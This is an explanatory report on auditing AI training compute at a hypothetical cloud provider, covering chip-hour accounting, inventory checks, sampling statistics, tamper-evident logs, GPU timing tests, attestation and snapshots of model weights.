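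Providers could measure the classifier's error rate themselves, using jobs whose type they already know, such as their own inference services and the training runs of customers who agree to take part. The hypothetical declared run would produce 1.9 million 30-second windows in an hour, about 70 times as many as Rahman and Tajdari had in total. But they would all come from one program, so the provider would learn little about how the classifier handles other customers' work. To estimate the error rate, a provider would need recordings from hundreds of different jobs, even if each recording lasted only a few minutes.

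## Accounting for every chip-hour in the fleet

An auditor could confirm every detail of the invented customer's declaration and still miss a bigger model that another customer trained without declaring it. To rule out any other run, the auditor has to know what all the remaining accelerators were doing for the whole 60 days. The method for this is compute accounting, in which the auditor assigns every chip-hour in the fleet to a known use and sees how many are left.

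### The chip-hour identity

Each chip-hour falls into one of five categories:

chips x hours = declared jobs + other identified jobs + idle time + maintenance + unexplained remainder

The equation is true by definition, since the remainder is whatever is left after subtracting the other four categories from the total. What the auditor learns from it depends on the evidence for each category. The result for the invented provider might look like this:

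| Category | Main evidence | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | Job entries, bill | 22.2 million | 15.4% |
| Other identified jobs | Bills, job entries, classifiers | 93.6 million | 65.0% |
| Idle time | Power readings, activity counters | 15.8 million | 11.0% |
| Maintenance | Repair records | 5.2 million | 3.6% |
| Unexplained remainder | Subtraction | 7.2 million | 5.0% |
| Total | Inventory x 1,440 hours | 144 million | 100% |

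The declared run has 22.2 million chip-hours instead of the declared 23 million because the table counts the gaps between restarts as idle time.

An auditor can clear a customer who rented fewer than 1.4 million chip-hours from the bill alone, because 10^25 FLOP takes at least that many even at full 8-bit speed. For customers above that amount, the auditor needs to check job entries or use a classifier. Accounts with the same owner count as one customer.

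Adding up totals from different records can hide a gap. If the auditor counts 7.2 million chip-hours twice, once from a bill and once from a job entry, the unexplained remainder can fall to zero while 5% of the fleet's chip-hours are still unaccounted for. A safer method is to build a timeline for each accelerator, identified by its serial number, and assign each hour only once. The invented fleet would need 100,000 timelines of 1,440 hours each, which an ordinary database can hold.

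Idle time needs particular care because there can be a lot of it and there is no customer to ask about it. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time. The survey covered GPU users rather than cloud companies, so the figure may not apply to a provider's fleet. But an auditor who took a provider's word that half of this fleet was idle could miss 10^26 FLOP of computation, assuming 40% utilisation. Power readings from the racks would expose a false claim of that size, because training on 5,000 H100s draws up to 3.5 megawatts and idle chips draw far less.

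### Checking the inventory

The total of 144 million chip-hours is correct only if the provider has exactly 100,000 accelerators. If its suppliers' invoices show that it bought 105,000, the provider has to explain what happened to the other 5,000, which it may have resold, returned as faulty or left in their boxes. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 could perform 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, as much as the unexplained 5% in the table, and none of their hours would appear in the table.

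Purchase records are a good starting point because the supplier keeps its own copy, and governments may hold another. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a US rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the US if the exporter reports the shipments every month. An auditor with access to those reports could compare them with an American provider's inventory in Malaysia, but the reports would not cover chips that never left the US.

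Some proposals would make these records universal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends one of them, Plan A, which is meant to support an agreement between the US and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. An auditor could then trace chips from the factory to the rack and ask about any that went missing.

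In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. New cutting-edge chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, which makes them comparatively easy to track. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. They suggest that owners of these chips report what they have and that inspectors visit to check that a random sample is there. If chips could be moved between visits, the site would also need cameras and perimeter controls.

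An inspector should sample from both the inventory and the machines on the floor. Picking serial numbers from the inventory and looking for the machines reveals entries for hardware that does not exist. With such entries, a provider could assign real jobs to imaginary accelerators in its records and use the real ones for something else. Picking machines on the floor and looking them up in the inventory reveals hardware that the provider left out. Neither test works for a room the inspector never enters, so the auditor also needs floor plans and the site's total power use.

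### How large a remainder is tolerable

In any real audit, some chip-hours will remain unexplained because records go missing, clocks are out of sync and some customers do not answer questions. The auditor therefore needs to know how many unexplained chip-hours would be enough to conceal a training run above a given threshold.

The hardware formula (chips x time x peak rate x utilisation) provides the answer, with N now covering the whole fleet and U standing for the utilisation that a hidden run might achieve. If the unexplained share is r, the unexplained chip-hours could have performed r x N x L x H x U operations. To rule out a run of size T, this has to be smaller than T:

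r < T / (N x L x H x U)

The tolerable share is the threshold divided by everything the fleet could have computed in the period. At 40% utilisation, the invented fleet could have computed 2.05 x 10^26 FLOP, so 10^25 is 4.9% of the total and 10^26 is 49%. A faster hidden run would need fewer chip-hours:

| Assumed speed of a hidden run | Tolerable remainder for 10^25 FLOP | Tolerable remainder for 10^26 FLOP |
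|---|---|---|
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 4.9% | 49% |
| 100% of 16-bit peak | 2.0% | 20% |
| 100% of 8-bit peak | 1.0% | 9.7% |

The account in the first table leaves a 5% remainder, which is just large enough to contain an undeclared run at the European threshold. Even on the strictest assumption, it is far too small to contain one at the Californian threshold.

The tolerable share shrinks as the fleet grows or the period lengthens, because the threshold stays the same. For a provider with a million H100s, it would be 0.49% at the European threshold and 4.9% at the Californian one. Over a full year, the invented provider could leave only 0.8% unexplained before the missing hours were enough to reach the European threshold. An auditor who checks every 60 days therefore has to carry the unexplained hours forward from one audit to the next. If 1% of chip-hours stayed unexplained in every audit,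 they would be enough for 10^25 FLOP after about 293 days.

The auditor can also tolerate fewer missing hours if they might have been used on a model it already knows about. The declared run used 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP, so undeclared work of 6.7 x 10^25 FLOP would take the same model past the Californian threshold. That is 33% of what the fleet could compute, compared with the 49% that a new model would need.

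The distribution of the unexplained hours matters as well as their number. The hours in the first table could come from 5,000 accelerators that are unaccounted for during all 60 days, or from an average of 72 hours on each of the 100,000. The first pattern is much more suspicious, because a large training run normally needs thousands of connected accelerators at once. The auditor can tell which pattern occurred from a timeline for each accelerator.

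### Where compute accounting fits

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task of checking compliance with AI rules into four subgoals. Their working paper for the research institute RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Applied to the invented case, the subgoals are:

| Subgoal | What the auditor has to verify | In the invented case |
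|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of compute took place as described | The customer trained its model on 16,000 accelerators for 60 days |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The model has passed any tests the law requires |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses | The other 121 million chip-hours contain no large training run |
| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters | The provider has no accelerators missing from its inventory |

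Assigning the fleet's chip-hours to known uses serves 2.A, and checking the inventory serves 2.B. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that inspectors would struggle to track them.

Their framework implies that an audit is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a careful cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If an auditor would detect 95% of hidden runs on listed machines but only 30% of unlisted clusters, a cheater will use an unlisted cluster and face a 30% chance of detection. Spending more on classifiers would not raise that chance.

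Baker and colleagues mention one exception, that small violations of different kinds can add up. Suppose 3% of the invented fleet's chip-hours are unexplained and the provider also has 3,000 accelerators that are not in its inventory. At 40% utilisation, each gap leaves room for about 6 x 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but together they leave room for 1.2 x 10^25. They suggest a buffer, such as testing each subgoal against half the real threshold, which each gap in this example would exceed on its own.

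Even if the set of timelines is complete, the declared jobs could hide other work. If the customer could have trained its model at 50% utilisation, it needed only 18.4 million of its 23 million chip-hours. It could have used the other 4.6 million to perform 8.2 x 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work at the same utilisation, and the auditor would still find every hour assigned to the declared run. To judge whether a job took longer than it should have, an auditor would need to know how efficiently a given program can run on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an open research problem.

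Scher and Thiergart apply compute accounting to one specific claim, that a country's known chips have not carried out a large training run. The argument has four steps:

1. Locate the chips.
2. Exclude sites that are too small to matter.
3. Keep a registry of what the chips at the remaining sites did, and let inspectors verify the entries.
4. Show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

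The data centre has to show that enough of its chip-hours were used for something other than a large training run, so an inspector does not have to find the run.

Scher and Thiergart warn that excluding small sites is risky, because developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium amount of compute. A single site with that many H100s, running at 40% utilisation, could reach the European threshold in 60 days.

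They also call the last step a "non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying work. One reason is that a classifier with a 1% miss rate can still miss a single long job from start to finish, putting all of its chip-hours in the wrong category.

Limiting the network could remove much of the need to classify workloads. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text that users exchange with a chatbot, but they are too slow for chips in different groups to train a model together efficiently. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could perform 2.6 x 10^23 FLOP in 60 days, less than 3% of the European threshold. An auditor who had confirmed the limit could clear these machines without finding out what each was running.

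Both papers assume that the cheater may be a government. Scher and Thiergart consider states that would spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement, whereas a commercial provider under domestic law would usually have fewer resources and more employees willing to report cheating.

### Fortnightly compute disclosures

The most detailed recent plan for an account of this kind is aimed at AI companies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to be able to prove that they have slowed the development of more capable models by moving compute to other work. Each company would log all the compute it uses. Every entry would contain the GPU-hours, the type of GPU and the time window, along with fields that depend on the type of work:

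| Type of work | Who ran it | What it ran on | Further fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens | Transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, number of tokens | Transcript, whether the output feeds into training, links to R&D jobs it launched |
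| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens | Transcript, links to the work it monitors |

The log would omit transcripts for customers whose contracts prohibit the company from keeping their data. In a hypothetical example, one R&D entry links 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 to a named employee, a training script and a dataset.

The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as "H100-equivalents". The ratio depends on the numerical precision used. By peak 16-bit rate, an A100 counts as 32% of an H100. But the A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it counts as only 16% of an H100 that is training in 8-bit. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

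Next, AI systems and human reviewers would sort the work according to whether it makes the company's models more capable. Capabilities work includes training, experiments on algorithms, data generation and any internal inference that supports them. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which they define as chips that are switched off or not in use, including spares, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Their example of a finished account has these shares:

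| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company would publish such an account regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify it. Each account would explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample, weighted by compute, of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work. Dean and Larsen would start by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting. They expect executives who might be liable for a false figure to have it checked carefully inside the company.

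They do not consider this baseline robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They are particularly worried about work done on compute outside the company and capabilities work under another label, both of which can happen without deliberate deception. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% despite these incentives.

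The 6% is a forecast based on their reasoning about how those measures would work, so an auditor should treat it with more caution than an error rate measured in a real audit. Whether an error of that size is acceptable also depends on the claim being verified. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a slowdown would cut the share of capabilities work from 66% to 20%, and an error of six percentage points could hardly hide that difference. But 6% of the invented fleet could perform 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at 40% utilisation, so the same error is too large to rule out a run at the European threshold. It would be small enough to rule out a run at the Californian threshold, unless the company had more than about 810,000 H100-equivalents.

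Fortnightly reports alone would not solve this problem. In two weeks, 6% of the hypothetical fleet could perform only 2.9 x 10^24 FLOP, but if the same run were hidden in that 6% every fortnight, its total would pass 10^25 FLOP during the fourth reporting period.

The log would also need a field naming the model if it were to be used to check declared training compute. R&D entries list code and datasets but not the model, so an auditor totaling the compute for one model would have to work out which entries belonged to it. The links between jobs would help, especially for reinforcement learning, where Dean and Larsen class the generated attempts as internal inference. The field for output that feeds into training would help identify synthetic data. A cloud provider could not fill in most of these fields for its customers, so the plan suits integrated developers better than the invented provider.

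The plan is part of a wider set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any rule to slow AI development needs such accounts, because a company could otherwise break the rule on machines that nobody monitors. Auditors would have to verify the reported uses of the compute they can see, which roughly corresponds to checking the identity's categories, and verify that there is no compute they cannot see, which roughly corresponds to checking its inventory.

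An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the government set minimum shares of a company's compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities work. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions, so any advance in capabilities would also benefit its competitors. If the 6% error is a share of total compute, it is larger than the 5% left for capabilities work, and a company could double that work without clearly exceeding the margin of error.

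### Checking a random sample

An auditor cannot examine every entry in a log that covers 144 million chip-hours, but a fairly small random sample can reveal widespread falsehood. Suppose a share f of the entries is false and each check is perfect. The chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 1 - f, and the chance that n checks all find nothing is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore:

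1 - (1 - f)^n

If 5% of entries are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. When the fraction of false entries, f, is small, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/f checks, regardless of how large the log is.

| False share | Perfect checks needed for 95% | Checks needed if each detects half the false entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

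A sample of random chip-hours is far more likely to include a large hidden run than a sample of random log entries, because one entry may cover a single accelerator for a minute and another may cover thousands for two months. Suppose the log has 100,000 entries and one of them conceals a run of 7.2 million chip-hours, 5% of the total. A random selection of 59 entries would include it about once in 1,700 audits. If the auditor instead picks 59 random chip-hours and checks the entry each one belongs to, the chance of including it is 95%. Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 projects is weighted by compute for this or a similar reason. If a tenth of the compute in that category were misdescribed, the sample would include a misdescribed project 96% of the time, although someone would still have to recognise the misdescription.

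Even if a sample contains no false entries, some of the logged chip-hours could be false, and the auditor has to add that possible share to the unexplained remainder. If 59 perfect checks find no false entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 5% of the logged chip-hours are false. If another 5% of the fleet is unexplained, nearly 10% could still be hidden training, or about 2 x 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. To exclude a run at the European threshold, the provider of the invented fleet could reduce the remainder to 1%, and the auditor could make 299 checks. If those checks also found no false entries, the two shares would total about 2%, within the 4.9% tolerance for a run at that utilisation.

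A check, such as re-running part of a job, can miss a false entry or wrongly flag a true one. Missed entries are easy to allow for. If each check detects a share s of the false entries it examines, the formula becomes 1 - (1 - s x f)^n. With s at one half, 59 checks would detect a 5% false share 78% of the time instead of 95%, and the auditor could return to 95% by doubling the number of checks.

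False flags are a bigger problem. Suppose each check detects 95% of false entries but also flags 3% of true ones. An audit of 59 checks would then flag at least one entry from an honest provider 83% of the time, so a single flag is weak evidence of a violation. The auditor could wait for five flags before raising an alarm, which would limit false alarms to about 3% of honest providers. But the chance of catching a provider with 5% false entries would fall to 47%. Getting it back to 95% with a similar false-alarm rate would take about 250 checks. Smaller violations are much harder to detect, and Baker and colleagues caution that random sampling may not be able to distinguish them easily from statistical noise.

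A second, more thorough check of each flagged entry is usually cheaper. If it reliably identified the false flags, 59 first checks would catch the dishonest provider 94% of the time, and an honest provider would face about two second checks per audit. These second checks might require access to a customer's code or interviews with staff, so the parties need to agree on them beforehand. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends testing the system in advance to learn what typically causes false flags, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that reliably ends with a finding of technical error or malice.

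## Whether the records can be altered or falsified

The calculations so far mostly assume that the records are genuine. But somebody may have changed a record after the software wrote it, or the record may have been false from the beginning. The first problem has a simple solution, which engineers already use for website certificates. The second is much harder, because an entry that lists 800 accelerators for a job that used 8,000 is wrong even if nobody changes it later. To detect the error, the auditor needs a second record from someone who had no part in writing the first, or a measurement that the suspected company cannot control.

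### Who can falsify which record

| Record | Customer | Provider | Chip maker | What would contradict a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and bill | Can give a false identity | Can write anything | No control | The customer's copy, bank payments |
| Job entries, shared cluster | Can choose misleading job names | Can write or delete anything | No control | Bills, telemetry, rack power |
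| Job entries, customer's own cluster | Can write or delete anything | No control | No control | The provider's bill, repair records, rack power |
| Telemetry | Can alter or stop it on rented machines | Can alter or stop it on shared clusters | Writes the firmware and driver behind the readings | Rack power, traffic counts at the switches |
| Rack power and switch counts | Can only change the job itself | Can write anything | No control | The electricity company's meter, the auditor's own sensors |
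| Chip inventory | No control | Can omit or invent chips | Keeps its own sales records | Suppliers' invoices, inspection |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | Can write anything | No control | No control | Re-running part of the training |
| Attestation reports | Can withhold them | Can withhold them | Controls the keys behind them | Physical inspection of the chip |

The table applies when the customer and the provider are separate companies that do not cooperate. A developer that is its own cloud provider has the powers in both the customer and provider columns. Google also designs its own chips, so it has the powers in all three columns.

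Falsifying one record usually creates a conflict with others. Suppose the invented provider ran a secret training job on 5,000 accelerators. To make them appear idle, it would have to delete the job entries, replace the telemetry and lower the rack power readings by up to 3.5 megawatts. The electricity company's meter would still include that power, so the rack readings would no longer add up to the site's total. The gap would be about 5% of the maximum load of all the accelerators, and an auditor without good figures for cooling and other equipment could easily overlook it.

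### Detecting changes to old entries

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect when someone has changed or deleted an old entry. It depends on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash.

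In the simplest design, a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. Here is a job log with four entries:

| Entry | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | Declared run: 16,000 accelerators, 3 hours | h1 = hash(A) |
| B | Another customer: 8,000 accelerators, 20 hours | h2 = hash(h1, B) |
| C | Weather simulation: 2,000 accelerators, 6 hours | h3 = hash(h2, C) |
| D | Declared run after a restart: 16,000 accelerators, 4 hours | h4 = hash(h3, D) |

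If the provider later changes B from 8,000 accelerators to 800, h2 changes, and so do h3 and h4, because each hash is calculated using the one before it. Deleting B or swapping it with C would also change h4. But the provider can quickly recalculate the whole chain, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. Only a witness, meaning someone outside the company who kept a copy of the original h4, can detect the change.

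Checking one old entry in a hash chain means going through all the later ones. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving the presence of one entry in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. Their own design needs 3 kilobytes. It is based on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs:

- a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries.
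- ab = hash(a, b) and cd = hash(c, d).
- root = hash(ab, cd).

The witness keeps only the root. To prove that B is in the log, the provider sends the auditor B, a and cd. The auditor hashes B to get b, combines a and b to get ab, combines ab and cd to get the root, and compares the result with the witness's copy. The auditor doesn't need to see A, C or D. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

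The tree also lets the provider prove that it has only added entries. Suppose the witness received the root hash(ab, c) when the log had three entries, A, B and C. After D is added, the root is hash(ab, cd). The provider sends ab, c and d to the auditor, who rebuilds the old root from ab and c and the new root from all three. If both match the witness's copies, A, B and C are the same in both versions. If the provider had altered B in the meantime, ab would be different, and the provider could not find three values that produce both roots.

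*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies essentially the same tree for logs of website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. It also describes a weakness that lets a dishonest log operator show different versions of the log to different people. The invented provider could send the regulator a root computed with 800 accelerators in entry B and send the customer a root computed with 8,000. Each would see a log that grew properly, and neither would notice the difference until they compared roots.

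The usual remedy is a gossip protocol, in which the log's users share the roots they have received with one another. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) proposed one for certificate logs in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, but Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) still considered the few existing protocols unsuited to near-term deployment. Gossip should be easier for a cloud provider's job log, which needs only a regulator, an auditor and a few dozen large customers as witnesses, whereas a certificate log has to serve browsers worldwide. An hourly root of 32 bytes adds up to 46 kilobytes in 60 days, so a customer could send the regulator its copies.

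How often a provider sends out roots matters more than the size of the roots. An entry is protected only once a root covering it has left the company, so a provider that sent out roots once a month could rewrite up to a month of history. Schneier and Kelsey's earlier log protects every entry written before an attacker takes over the machine. That helps an honest provider whose system is hacked, but it does little for an auditor who suspects the provider itself. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's owner is untrusted and conclude that somebody has to examine the log frequently.

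Computing the hashes would take the provider little processing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. If each of the invented provider's 12,500 machines bundled each minute of telemetry into one entry, the log would receive about 208 entries a second. Their design also lets the log's owner delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A provider could therefore follow its normal retention limits without making every deletion look suspicious.

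### Entries that are false or missing from the start

If the provider writes 800 accelerators in entry B on the day of the job, the hashes will preserve the false number. If it never writes entry B, the log will contain three entries and every proof will succeed. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can secretly hide or change an entry once it is properly in the log.

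Certificate logs have the same limitation. Laurie and colleagues write that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they let a website's owner search for certificates issued in the site's name and notice any the owner did not request. Browsers are eventually supposed to reject unlogged certificates, so a false certificate kept out of the logs would then be useless.

Job records could work in a similar way. Customers could search the log for jobs under their names, which would expose a provider that attributed its own secret run to one of them. However, an unlogged job would still run, so the provider needs another reason to log it. Compute accounting provides one, because hours without a job entry remain unexplained unless the provider claims they were idle time or maintenance.

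Requiring companies to commit to their records early also makes the records harder to falsify. A company that must send out a root hash of its records every hour has to decide what to write before it knows which machines will fail next week, which racks an inspector will visit or what another customer will tell the auditor. Writing a consistent false history would be much easier after it knew these things. A regulator might therefore want hashes of telemetry and job entries even from companies it does not intend to audit soon.

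### Forged counters and timing tests

Telemetry would be more trustworthy if the chip itself kept a sealed record of its activity, but current GPUs cannot do this, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). Even the H100 has no sealed logging, and anyone with administrator rights on the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. In the invented case, the customer has those rights on its 2,000 machines, so its engineers could have forged the 50% tensor activity that supported its declaration.

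Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that do not rely on the counters. An outside computer, the challenger, sends the GPU a task based on fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer. They built four such tests:

| Test | Task | What delays the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | Other work on the chip's cores and memory |
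| Sequential puzzle | Square large numbers many times, each step using the last result | Other work on the ordinary arithmetic cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large tables of random numbers | Other work on the tensor cores |
| Memory test | Hash a large block of random data kept in the chip's memory | Moving the block out of that memory |

The researchers ran the first two on a T4, a small older GPU, and the other two on an H100, with language models answering prompts on the same chip. Larger models generally caused longer delays. The hash puzzle is the least precise because finding a solution depends on luck, so the auditor has to average many attempts. The time needed to solve the sequential puzzle is much more predictable.

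The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and issued challenges at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. When the data had moved to the computer's main memory, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer, over 550 measurements. A 72-billion-parameter language model did not fit on the chip alongside the random data, so some of the data had to move off it and the delay was obvious.

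These tests are a poor way to measure a declared run. The three puzzles use computing power that the customer is paying for, and the memory test fills three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip. The tests are better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle. In the invented account, 11,000 accelerators are idle on average, and the auditor has little evidence for this apart from the provider's own readings. The provider could fill the idle accelerators' memory with the auditor's random data and answer challenges until a customer needs the chips.

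Even then, the remaining 20 gigabytes on each of 11,000 chips add up to 220 terabytes, far more than a large model needs, so the auditor would have to fill more of the memory or add the matrix puzzle. Another check in the design identifies the model of GPU that responded but not the individual chip, so one H100 could respond in place of another. Challenging all the idle chips at once would reduce that problem.

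Monfared and colleagues describe their results as heuristic indicators rather than proof. Inference was the only workload that competed with their tests. They do not give rates of false alarms or missed cases, so their results do not yet show how often an honest provider with a slow network would fail.

### Attestation and trusted execution environments

Hardware security could instead protect the counters themselves. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that their training classifier needs when the company under suspicion controls the machines:

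1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get its readings from a source that the machine's other software cannot alter. Otherwise the operator can return invented values.
2. **Signed telemetry.** The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware, so that nobody on the way to the auditor can replace them. The signature must also cover a fresh random number, or the operator could send last week's readings from an innocent job.
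3. **Attested monitoring software.** The auditor needs proof that the program and its classifier are the approved versions, since a modified classifier could label everything as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari treat cloud customers as less dangerous because they assume customers control only their own programs, not the operating system. That is true on a shared cluster, but a bare-metal customer also controls the operating system, so an auditor who relies on that customer's telemetry needs the same guarantees.

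Attestation, the signed statement about a device's software, could provide much of this. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for checking that key's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of firmware before running it.
3. The auditor sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
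5. The auditor checks the signature against the certificate and the hashes against a list of approved firmware.

A valid attestation result shows which software the chip loaded, but not how much arithmetic the chip did, unless the approved software measures that and signs the measurement. Attestation therefore lets an auditor trust a good counter, but the auditor still needs the counter. On an H100 in confidential computing, an auditor currently cannot have both attestation and activity counters, because the only mode that keeps the counters on fails attestation.

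The monitoring program could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The operator could then switch the program off but not change its results, and the auditor would at least see that a report was missing. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken such environments in practice, that Nvidia's confidential mode has also been defeated at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim protection against advanced physical attacks. An auditor who distrusts the provider cannot dismiss physical attacks, because the provider has the machines in its own building.

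*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes future chips that could produce verifiable reports of how much compute a training run used. The report draws on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. The components it discusses include secure meters and monotonic counters, which can go up but never down. A monotonic counter of arithmetic operations would come close to measuring FLOP directly, although it would also count recomputation and repeated steps.

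O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering essential, possibly even against attackers with the resources of a state. They also stress that hardware changes take a long time to reach commercial production. A sealed counter in a chip designed next year would not protect the 100,000 H100s that the hypothetical provider already has.

### Snapshots of the model's weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed recording the model itself. A model's weights, another word for its parameters, are in the memory of the chips while they train it. In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally records part of the weights in a form that an inspector can check later:

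1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware pauses the job and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy and keeps the hash where the developer cannot change it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and regular saved copies of the whole model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
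5. The developer has to produce the weights that match each hash and the transcript that led to them.

The weights have to be hashed at a random moment, because a developer who knew the moment in advance could swap in other weights. The developer cannot invent different weights afterwards, since they would not match the hash. Shavit expects it would be very difficult to find a second plausible training history that ends in exactly the same weights.

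Inspectors do not have to visit every chip, because a large run leaves traces on thousands of them. At the rate Shavit assumes, one snapshot per chip every ten days, a chip that trained for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Sixty would be enough for a run of 1.27 x 10^26 FLOP. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so inspecting the hypothetical provider would take one inspector less than a year.

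The guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before the threshold does not prove the developer went past it. A regulator could allow for this by halving the threshold in the calculation. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a hidden run uses every chip at full speed. A run at 40% utilisation needs two and a half times as many chip-hours and would be easier to find.

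Shavit relies on physical inspection as well as firmware. Anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. Shavit also recommends open designs for the part of the chip that checks its firmware, to make hidden backdoors less likely. An auditor who suspects the chip maker of helping the developer would need those open designs, because the maker writes and signs the logging firmware.

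Snapshots would also slow the job down. If each of the 16,000 accelerators in the invented run took a snapshot every ten days, there would be one about every 54 seconds. The chips have to stay in step, so if each snapshot paused the whole run for one second, training would take about 2% longer.

The proposal's largest gap is its handling of work other than AI training. The firmware cannot easily recognise such work, for example a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the others. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. An auditor of the invented provider would have to account for the exempt chips by other means.

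### Re-running part of the training

The auditor also has to check that the developer's transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit builds on a method called proof of learning, in which the auditor selects several pairs of consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and repeats only the training between them. Each repeated segment passes if it produces a model close to the second checkpoint.

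A passing segment is useful evidence because it confirms the model's size and the number of tokens the model processed in those steps. These are the P and D in the developer's formula, and an auditor cannot get them from the provider's records. A passing segment does not show whether the same customer trained other models.

The result has to be close but need not be identical, because large training runs are not exactly reproducible. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two fours first gives 1,010. Thousands of chips do not always add their results in the same order, and the tiny differences grow over many steps.

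The auditor therefore needs a tolerance loose enough for honest segments to pass but tight enough to stop a developer from passing off invented checkpoints as real ones. Shorter segments leave less time for the differences to grow and allow a tighter tolerance, but they require more checkpoints.

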